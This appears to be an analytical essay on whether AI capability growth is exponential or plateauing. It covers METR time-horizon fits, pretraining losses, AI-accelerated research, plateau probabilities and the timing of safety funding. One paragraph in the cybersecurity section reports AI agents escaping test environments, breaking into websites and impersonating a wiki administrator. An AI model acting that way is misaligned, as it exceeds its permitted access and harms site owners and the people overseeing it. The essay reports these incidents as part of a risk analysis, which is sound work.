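This comparison is in-sample, so each curve is tested on the same data used to fit it. The single logistic curve also had an advantage because it was the only one fitted to minimise the error in the table. The exponential two-part model in the last row turns into METR's exponential when its reasoning term is close to zero, so it could have had nearly the same error as METR's. Its error is more than eight times as large because it was fitted to a different target. The table is therefore weak evidence on whether growth is logistic or exponential.

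Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations themselves. They say that the comparison isn't fair, that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that they aren't offering a rigorous forecast of their own. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. But they also write in their abstract that the data do not support exponential growth, a much stronger claim. They repeat it in the title of the version for the ICML machine learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

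### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

METR and the Wharton group fitted the same kind of curve to nearly the same data and got inflection points years apart. The reason is easiest to see in logarithms. Every logistic curve with ceiling K satisfies

ln x = ln C + r·t + ln(1 − x/K)

The first two terms on the right describe plain exponential growth, where C is a constant and r is the initial growth rate. Only the last term contains the ceiling, K, and it is close to zero until x is a sizeable fraction of K. The logistic curve is only 10% below the exponential when x reaches 10% of the ceiling, 25% below at 25%, and 50% below at the inflection point.

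METR's estimates for individual models are usually uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. As an illustration, suppose the errors were independent and the exponential trend were known exactly. Detecting a gap of two standard errors between that trend and a curve that levels off would then take about 45 models at 10% of the ceiling, six at 25%, and one at the inflection point. In practice, forecasters also have to estimate the trend, which makes the ceiling harder to find. Comparing models is somewhat easier because METR tests them on many of the same tasks.

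Other statistical methods have the same problem. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the data, including one that levels off. All four fit equally well but give different forecasts. The 95% range for reaching a time horizon of 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 if growth is exponential, and July 2028 to March 2032 if it is faster than exponential.

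### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

A logistic curve fits best in the Wharton comparison because the paper measures errors in minutes. METR's original estimate for GPT-4 was 5.4 minutes. If a curve predicts twice that, the squared error is about 29. The estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 173 minutes, and a curve that is off by 10% has a squared error of about 300. That 10% error counts ten times as much as the twofold error on GPT-4, so the older models hardly affect the fit.

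The reconstructed logistic curve fits the 2025 models well, but it gives GPT-4 a time horizon of less than half a minute. It gives GPT-2 less than a thousandth of a second, while METR's estimate was about two seconds. These errors are very large on a logarithmic scale, where the exponential curve fits much better.

Logarithms are the better choice here because the uncertainty in METR's estimates is proportional to their size. The original interval for GPT-4 ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes and the one for GPT-5 from 68 to 281, each about half to twice the estimate. Squared error in minutes treats both measurements as equally precise, although GPT-5's interval is 27 times as wide. With logarithms, however, many earlier points on an exponential trend can outweigh a few recent ones that have begun to fall below it. This is a reason to examine the newest models separately, and more of them soon became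 available.

### What METR measured next

METR had already published the first contrary measurement in December 2025, when it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes. That was well above the reconstructed ceiling, though the interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes was wide enough to include it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists GPT-5.2 at about 5.9 hours. Later in February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and even the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May.

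The two-part model did little better. It predicted that METR's trend would continue until July 2026 and then plateau. At one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes to a little over six hours by then. The best AI systems reached at least twice that before July 2026. METR's switch to a larger task suite explains some of the gap, but it raised the estimates for recent systems by at most 55%.

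In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for mistaken S-curves on Astral Codex Ten. He noted that the next model after the analysis landed far above the fitted curve. All exponential growth ends eventually, he wrote, but not necessarily when someone analyses it. He argued that anyone who predicts an early end should either explain what will cause it or base the estimate on how long the trend has lasted. This criticism is fair as applied to the single logistic curve, but less fair to Ge and colleagues, who had said they were not making a forecast and had asked others to test the competing models on new data.

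People who expected continued growth also underestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By early March she considered her forecast much too conservative. The horizon reported in November, about a working week, is close to the top of her range.

In its January revision, METR found that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from METR's change of tasks, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for newer models. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, for the November update.

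Part of the fast growth may also come from tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Models crossed most of that range between 2023 and early 2025. If it explained the fast growth, progress should have slowed afterwards. But between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, with one of 320 minutes, the time horizon still doubled about every 113 days. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

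There is some evidence of slower progress outside benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. Naam estimates that if METR's scale carried over to real work, the best models in September should have had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. The horizon was about 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal figures and 9 minutes in Google's, so the estimate was 133 and 177 times too high. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

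A low level does not by itself mean slow growth, and four months of data from one company is very little. Some real tasks may also be impossible for anyone to complete, an objection Naam discusses. But his figures are evidence against assuming that everything AI does improves as fast as its benchmark results. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

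### Epoch AI's test on unseen data

Epoch AI's test in April 2026 avoided the main weakness of the Wharton comparison by judging curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For METR's time horizons, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the models released up to January 2024 and predicted the time horizons of later models. It then added one model to the fitting data and repeated the process. The main score was the average error in the logarithm of the time horizon over the next six months. Epoch AI did the same for its own capabilities index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, the machine learning problems on which progress had not accelerated.

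On the other three measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remained uncertain. For WeirdML, a single straight line did best, but WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. The conclusions still held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only the main numbered releases of the large companies.

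Epoch AI did not test the Wharton hypothesis directly, because none of its eight curves had a ceiling, and it constrained several of them so that they could only accelerate. But the pair of straight lines could have shown slower growth among reasoning models, and it showed faster growth. That is good evidence against a slowdown before April 2026, at least in programming and mathematics. It doesn't indicate where a ceiling might be, since a logistic curve far below its ceiling would have made almost the same predictions as an exponential.

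More recent evidence also suggests that progress is not stalling, but it is harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) dates the doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to October 2025, and Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and METR says that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

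### How soon could anyone recognise a plateau?

Suppose the best time horizon has been doubling every four months and then stops growing. Outsiders will notice once the newest models are too far below the old trend for measurement error to explain the gap. The table gives an illustrative calculation that assumes the old trend is known exactly.

| Shortfall from the old trend | If growth stops | If growth halves |
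|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Factor of 4 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Factor of 5.5 | 10 months | 20 months |

A factor of two is roughly the margin of error for a model in the middle of METR's range. The 5.5 is the upper margin for Claude Opus 4.6, which was near the limit of what the tasks could measure. Because the best models tend to be near that limit, the bottom row is more realistic.

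Even these delays assume a steady flow of new models. In the series that Ge and colleagues used, 22 months passed between GPT-3 in May 2020 and the next record in March 2022, and nearly eight months passed between the first two versions of GPT-4 in 2023. Anyone who treated a year without a record as a plateau would have declared one in 2021. The gaps have been much shorter since 2024, so a year without a record would be stronger evidence of a plateau now.

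The measurements can also fail just when people need them. Between May and November 2026, METR had no reliable time-horizon estimates above 16 hours, so its chart could not have shown progress stopping at 20 hours that summer. In the title of the November update, Kinniment and colleagues say that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* describes a similar problem with earlier models. METR's confidence intervals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better.

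Outsiders would be convinced of a stall sooner if it appeared in time horizons, composite indices and companies' internal work at the same time than if only one of them went flat. A reasonable guess is that they would need about a year to recognise a complete stop in AI progress, and closer to two to recognise that growth had halved. They would need longer to learn whether the stop was temporary, since a technology that has been flat for three years may well recover within ten.

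AI companies would probably know about a stall before the public, because they see the results of failed training runs and of models they never release. In 2024, the public learned of the weak returns to pretraining through leaks to journalists, months before GPT-4.5 came out.

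## How likely is a lasting AI plateau now?

As of December 2026, no public measure showed AI progress stalling, although outsiders might need a year to notice if it had. Forecasters can estimate the chance of a stall from how long the trend has lasted, from the inputs that AI companies depend on, or from the growing share of AI research that AI systems do themselves. These methods give different estimates, and none is good enough to use alone.

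### The Lindy rule

The Lindy rule is a default for trends that nobody understands. Suppose a trend will last L years in total, and someone comes across it at a random moment, when it is t years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, t/L, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend has at least x years left if L is at least t + x, which is the same as saying that t/L is at most t/(t + x). So

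P(at least x more years) = t/(t + x)

Astral Codex Ten applies this rule to AI and dates the trend from 2019. Under the rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 7/9 chance of lasting two more years, and so a 22% chance of ending sooner. Its median remaining life is seven years, since it has a 50% chance of lasting that much longer. The mean is infinite because very long lives remain fairly likely, including a 10% chance of lasting another 63 years.

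The result depends heavily on when the trend began:

| Start of the trend | Age in years | Ends within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 | 14 | 12% | 26% | 42% |
| Scaling of language models, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 42% | 59% |
| Reasoning models, late 2024 | 2.25 | 47% | 69% | 82% |

Each row is about the end of a different trend. If the fast growth that began with reasoning models ended, AI might go back to improving at its earlier rate. The first two rows are more relevant to a plateau, because a plateau would also end the older trends.

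Even those rows overstate the risk of a plateau, because a trend can also end by speeding up or by continuing at a lower rate. The rule doesn't predict how a trend will end. It also assumes that people look at a random moment, but they tend to ask about AI progress just after something dramatic. Forecasters also know something about what drives AI progress, which is a reason to treat the 22% as a starting point.

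### Compute, power, money and data

The most explicit model of how an input could slow AI down comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. It has two equations:

- Y = F(A·C)
- dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and E is the compute used for experiments. β and λ are positive constants. In the first equation, doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute. In the second, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and each further percentage gain is harder to find because β is positive.

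Dividing the second equation by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That growth can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If F is a power law with exponent γ, and both kinds of compute grow at rate g, then

growth of time horizon = γ·(1 + λ/β)·g

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of time horizons. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year, so time horizons would flatten gradually.

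To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. However, the line bent slightly downwards at the top, and they had to infer many of the horizons from benchmark scores. They do not consider the evidence decisive.

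They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The model projects a time horizon of one month at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029. At 80% success, it projects the same horizon seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. For example, if the horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to 14, each remaining doubling adds seven months to the delay.

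Growth since then has changed which milestones a slowdown would delay. The best models could complete tasks that take a person about a week by November 2026. If their time horizon keeps doubling every 110 days, it will reach a working month in mid-2027, before OpenAI's planned slowdown begins.

The model also assumes that only compute limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. An appendix adds research labour as a second input. If AI systems did the work of ever more researchers, research labour could keep growing after compute growth slowed, and the delay would shrink.

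Other experts think the present approach is already close to its limits. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel to review the field every five years. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel reported in November 2026 that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel does not predict a halt, but it expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, which amounts to replacing one input with another.

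The panel's warning about money is more worrying for continued growth, since the other inputs depend on it. The report says that investment in data centres and chips has passed that of earlier booms, and that AI "is not yet paying its way". Power is another constraint because data centres strain energy supplies. Constantin notes that American voters had just rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Local opposition can slow construction, though it leaves existing data centres running.

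A funding collapse looks less likely while AI revenue is growing quickly. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. But revenue growth doesn't guarantee profit, and eightfold growth can't last long, since three more years of it would multiply revenue by 512. If revenue growth slows before spending does, investors may lose patience.

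The biggest training runs may also matter less than the panel's concern about cost suggests. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many far fewer. Those models included some of the most capable available. The figure covers only individual training runs, not the experiments that led up to them.

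### What the pretraining losses show

AI companies usually keep their pretraining results secret, but OpenAI and Anthropic published some in late 2026. They reported pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. As the model reads text it has not seen before, it assigns a probability to each correct next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A lower loss means better predictions.

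OpenAI's chief scientist published model losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) so that developers could agree on shared safety limits. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Even this small drop in loss, from 0.91 to 0.76, raises the typical probability of the correct token from 40% to 47%. OpenAI expects further large gains in ability at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

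Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss data. The first falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and the second by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. The loss was nearly flat for most of the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier.

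OpenAI's pretraining appeared to plateau for three years, but the stall was temporary. Someone inside the company who saw only this curve in late 2025 could reasonably have thought that pretraining would bring no further gains. Meanwhile, AI capability kept growing because reasoning training made up for the stall. Raschka had maintained throughout that pretraining was not plateauing, and the recovery supports his view better than the three flat years do.

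The curve may be misleading. OpenAI measured the losses on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which could hide some real progress during the flat years. Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much of the recent improvement came from more compute.

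Anthropic replied with its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), its chief science officer stresses that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning. That omission matters, because a model can have a worse loss and still be more capable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the reasoning model o3 a higher loss than GPT-4.5 (about 0.902 against 0.876), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's capability index (149 against 137). The two companies use different test data, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic's curve also falls over time, and 机器之心 reports a large further drop for an unreleased model from November.

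These results weaken the claim that a shortage of data is about to stop AI progress, since pretraining was improving faster in 2026 than it had in years. They don't refute the AI100 panel, which published twelve days before OpenAI and expected better algorithms to take over, but they suggest that this change may already have happened.

### AI doing AI research

If AI systems can do AI research, they could help companies get past limits that human researchers would take years to overcome. The best evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half,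 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. This counts against the simple version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which only faster growth in compute can make time horizons grow faster, though experimental compute might have grown faster than training compute.

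Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could reflect a single jump, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but outsiders can't examine those models or the evidence that Anthropic redacted. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

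Work at OpenAI also seems to be getting faster. Company figures cited in 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) show that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed alone doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The October share is still much lower than one would expect from METR's time horizons.

The boldest forecasts assume that the speedup will compound as better AI accelerates the research that improves it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation of METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also changed its view because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this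 as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up the AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

These forecasts have moved a lot in one year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and criticised their own main method, because nobody knows which time horizon would be enough to replace programmers. The forecasts then moved sharply in the November update because of one assessment with a wide range. All of these updates moved towards earlier dates, which suggests that the group had been too cautious, although forecasts that shift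 this easily could shift back.

A speedup need not compound. Suppose that each improvement in AI makes research faster, and that the faster research yields a further improvement r times as large. The total gain is then

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. If r reaches 1, the process sustains itself. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the real feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. In this simplified picture, r would be between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop would add only 11% to 25% to each improvement. Naam argues that ideas get harder to find and that each further step takes exponentially more resources.

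Limited compute is one reason the loop might be weak. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that engineers who write code much faster must still wait for chips to test it. He mentions informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a twelvefold productivity gain. If that figure is even roughly right, and progress has only doubled, something other than labour is already limiting research.

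Naam wrote in September, before METR's report and OpenAI's losses, that progress was not accelerating. That claim now looks doubtful. His estimate of the loop's strength could still be right, because AI can make research much faster without starting a runaway process. Either way, he was arguing against an explosion rather than predicting a plateau, and he expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

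Ord takes a similar position. In an interview with Wiblin, a podcast host, recorded in July 2026, he called an intelligence explosion credible but unlikely. His median date for transformative AI, which he defines as AI able to take over the world and to at least double the pace of science, is 2038, but he could not rule out it arriving within nine months. He thought much depends on whether progress needs only many small improvements, which current models may be able to find, or rare creative ideas, which they had not yet shown they could produce. Ord also spoke before METR's report, and before AI solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Solving a problem that people have posed is different from inventing a new approach to AI, but the later results should make it a little less doubtful that AI could invent one.

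### A combined estimate

In the estimates below, a stall is at least a year of little or no growth in AI capability across several independent measures, and a lasting plateau is a stall that continues for ten years. The percentages are illustrative judgments and don't come from any published source.

| Basis | Stall starts by end of 2028 | Stall starts by end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Lindy rule, trend from 2019 | 7–11% | 14–21% |
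| Inputs | 5–15% | 15–35% |
| AI doing AI research | 2–10% | 10–40% |
| Combined, any stall | 5–20% | 15–40% |
| Combined, lasting plateau | under 1% to 5% | 1–10% |

The Lindy row assumes that between a third and a half of the ways the trend could end are stalls. The inputs row starts from the three AI winters, when funding collapsed. Three collapses in the seventy years since the field's founding workshop in 1956 is about 4% a year, or 8% over two years and 19% over five. The range around those figures is wide because today's spending is unprecedented, but so is revenue growth. OpenAI also plans for compute to keep growing at its usual rate until 2028, which makes a stall less likely before then.

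In the third row, the two-year figure is low because METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress. The five-year range is much wider because a field that improves twice as fast reaches its limits sooner, if there are any nearby.

The combined range allows for the possibility that people may choose to stop, which none of the three approaches captures well. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists reports from late November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model over safety concerns and that OpenAI had endorsed a slower pace without making specific commitments. A voluntary delay by one company might barely show in public measures. An agreement among governments could cause a real stall, though probably only for as long as the agreement lasted.

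Most stalls should be temporary. Under the Lindy rule, a stall that has lasted one year has a 1/10 chance of reaching ten. The historical range gives a similar answer. If a third of one-year stalls reach three years, and 10% to 50% of those reach ten, then 3% to 17% of one-year stalls reach ten years. The table uses a higher range, 5% to 25%, because a stall across all of AI would probably mean that money or political permission had disappeared, and AI funding took six years or more to recover after the AI winters. Multiplying this range by the chance of a stall gives the last row.

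A wait of more than a decade for dangerous AI is considerably more likely than a lasting plateau. If time horizons kept doubling every four months until 2038, Ord's median, they would double more than 30 times. That date therefore makes sense only if growth slows a great deal or time horizons fail to measure something essential. Ord gives reasons they might, for example that even a very intelligent system might lack the experience that senior jobs require. Slower growth and missing abilities could delay catastrophe-level AI for many years even if no measure of capability levelled off.

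### Would today's level already be dangerous?

If AI capability stopped at today's level, existing systems could still do serious harm, though perhaps not on a catastrophic scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review covered only the risks of AI automating research, not whether the same models could help someone cause a catastrophe in other ways, such as with biological weapons.

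The harm is easiest to see in cybersecurity. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and took unauthorised actions, including breaking into websites. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to share notes on their tasks, and some impersonated its administrator. In December, three US agencies and eight large companies called for a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attack by quantum computers. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz, writing as Zvi (2026), links the call to recent advances in code-breaking and cybersecurity. Those advances, if they hold up, will remain usable even if models never improve again.

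A plateau would also begin above the level of the public models. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored well above its best released one. Other developers would keep catching up with the leaders during a plateau.

A plateau that began later would leave AI even more capable. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 64-fold in the two years to the end of 2028. The chance of a lasting plateau below the catastrophe level is therefore smaller than the 1–10% chance of any lasting plateau, and it shrinks with every year of continued growth. A funder would need strong evidence to estimate it at more than 5%.

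## When should safety money be spent if the date of powerful AI is unknown?

A lasting plateau that would make safety work unnecessary is unlikely, but powerful AI could still be anywhere from a year to more than a decade away. A funder with a fixed sum has to divide it among those years without knowing which will matter. Money spent now helps even if powerful AI comes soon, while money saved earns a return and can go to problems that people understand better by then. The published models of this trade-off mostly ignore plateaus, but they can be used to work out what a plateau would change.

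### Ord's reasons for early and late work

Toby Ord set out the main considerations in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. His reason for delaying work was what he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. For example, someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more.

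He also gave four reasons for working early:

- Course setting: a change of direction is worth more the sooner it happens. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, every year of delay adds to the mistake.
- Self-improvement: someone who takes a degree early in their career has more years in which to use it.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting people could lead to a hundred hours of work later, because some recruits will recruit others. This slows down once the people who are easiest to interest have joined.
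- Serial depth: builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and deep research may be serial in the same way.

Ord was least certain about serial depth, because examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. Some safety work, such as a new doctoral programme, takes longer.

He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended concentrating on growth, self-improvement and course setting for a decade, then moving towards direct research on particular risks. Some early research would still be worthwhile, for example to find out whether a risk was real or to make the field respectable.

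This advice assumed that powerful AI was decades away. Survey respondents at the time gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2040 or 2050, then 25 to 35 years away. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, and researchers can already study systems that do part of the work at AI companies. Both changes favour direct research over recruiting people who would do their best work in the 2040s. A stall of a few years wouldn't reverse this, because researchers could keep studying existing systems.

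### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned the problem into equations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence over the way companies and governments develop AI. With the default values, the equations are:

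- money: dM/dt = r·M − x_R − x_I
- research: dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03·R
- influence: dI/dt = c·x_I^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25·I
- preparedness: S = (γ·R^ρ + (1 − γ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)
- chance of success: Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l·(S − S₀)))
- objective: U = ∫ Q(t)·p(t)·e^(−d·t) dt

The fund M earns a return r, and the funder takes out x_R for research and x_I for influence. The powers 0.3 and 0.2 produce diminishing returns, so doubling spending makes research grow only 23% faster and influence only 15% faster. Research goes out of date slowly, but influence loses half its value in about three years without upkeep. Influence also becomes more expensive as more groups compete for it, which the falling factor c represents.

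Preparedness combines research and influence, where γ sets their relative importance and ρ sets how well one can replace the other. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness. S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance, and l is the steepness of the curve.

The objective is a sum over all possible arrival dates. Each term is the probability p(t) that AGI arrives at time t, multiplied by the chance of success given what the funder has built up by then. The discount rate d, 2% a year, mainly accounts for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

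The table gives the model's recommended annual spending as a share of the fund, averaged over 2022 to 2030. The median is the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 35% | 8% | 5% |

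An earlier median AGI date always means faster spending. A harder safety problem means faster spending if AGI is likely by 2030, but slower spending if it is likely to come later. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. In the hard case, the funder starts on the flat part of the curve, and the midpoint is 6.5 times as steep as the start. In the easy case, the midpoint is only 1.3 times as steep. A funder facing a hard problem with decades to go benefits from saving until it can spend enough to reach the steep part, but saving doesn't help if only a few years are left.

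The broad pattern in Cook and Corlouer's results is more trustworthy than any single percentage, because their figures are inconsistent in places. For the hard case with a 2050 median, they give the recommended rate as 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different passages. For the medium case with a 2040 median, they say the best schedule does about 30% better than spending 4% a year, but the gain in their table is 14.9%.

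In that table, the best schedule improves on spending a constant 4% by anywhere from under 2% to 39%. The size of the fund matters about as much as the timing, since halving the fund lowers the objective by 31%.

The model can also include a "fire alarm", a short period before arrival when the funder knows that AGI is coming. A six-month warning in which the funder spends 10% of the money raises the objective by 36%, and a one-year warning with 20% of the money raises it by 56%. Including an alarm also increases the recommended spending before it, possibly because earlier research makes last-minute research more productive in the model.

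The sizes of these gains are unreliable because they depend on the unit of money. The model raises research spending to the power 0.05 during the alarm instead of 0.3, so counting in thousands of dollars rather than millions would cut the relative productivity of last-minute research to less than a fifth of its value. The spending rates in the table don't have this problem, since they assume no alarm.

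The model's inputs are now out of date. The fund starts with $4 billion, based on an estimate that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible, held about $32 billion. More than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt within three weeks of publication. The model also assumes that the fund grows by 20% a year at first, and slower growth would lower the recommended spending rate. Cook chose the values, in some cases after no more than five minutes' thought.

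When Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, the best constant spending rate fell to 4–6% a year, though this version used few samples. That was still higher than the movement's actual rate, which Cook and Corlouer put at no more than 3%.

Another puzzling result of the model is that spending should be faster both when research is highly serial and when it is highly parallel. Cook and Corlouer left the serial result unexplained. They think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research by anyone else. This omission matters more now that AI companies do a lot of safety research themselves and AI can speed some of it up.

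Their second model is closer to Ord's argument. The funder builds up capacity, such as skilled people and trust, and converts some of it into direct work that soon loses its value. For a median arrival date of 2040 or 2050, the optimal plan initially converts at most about 3% of capacity a year, compared with 5–10% for a median of 2030. But the plan puts the greatest effort after the most likely arrival date, which suggests that the model gives too much weight to growth.

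### Better forecasts, leftover money and other funders

An extension of the main model estimates how much a funder gains from better forecasts by comparing two median dates for powerful AI, 2027 and 2039. If a funder who was certain of one becomes certain of the other and adjusts the spending schedule, the objective rises by 20% or 35%, depending on the direction. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the earlier date gains very little. A slightly higher probability of a stall therefore gives funders little reason to change their plans.

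Optimal spending is much slower in a simpler model, where the funder sets its spending rate once a decade without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. The model assumes that everyone dies if the research falls short. If AGI is expected in about 2050, optimal spending peaks at about 3% of the fund a year. If the median arrival date is only ten years away, it is 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% afterwards. If the median is a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years.

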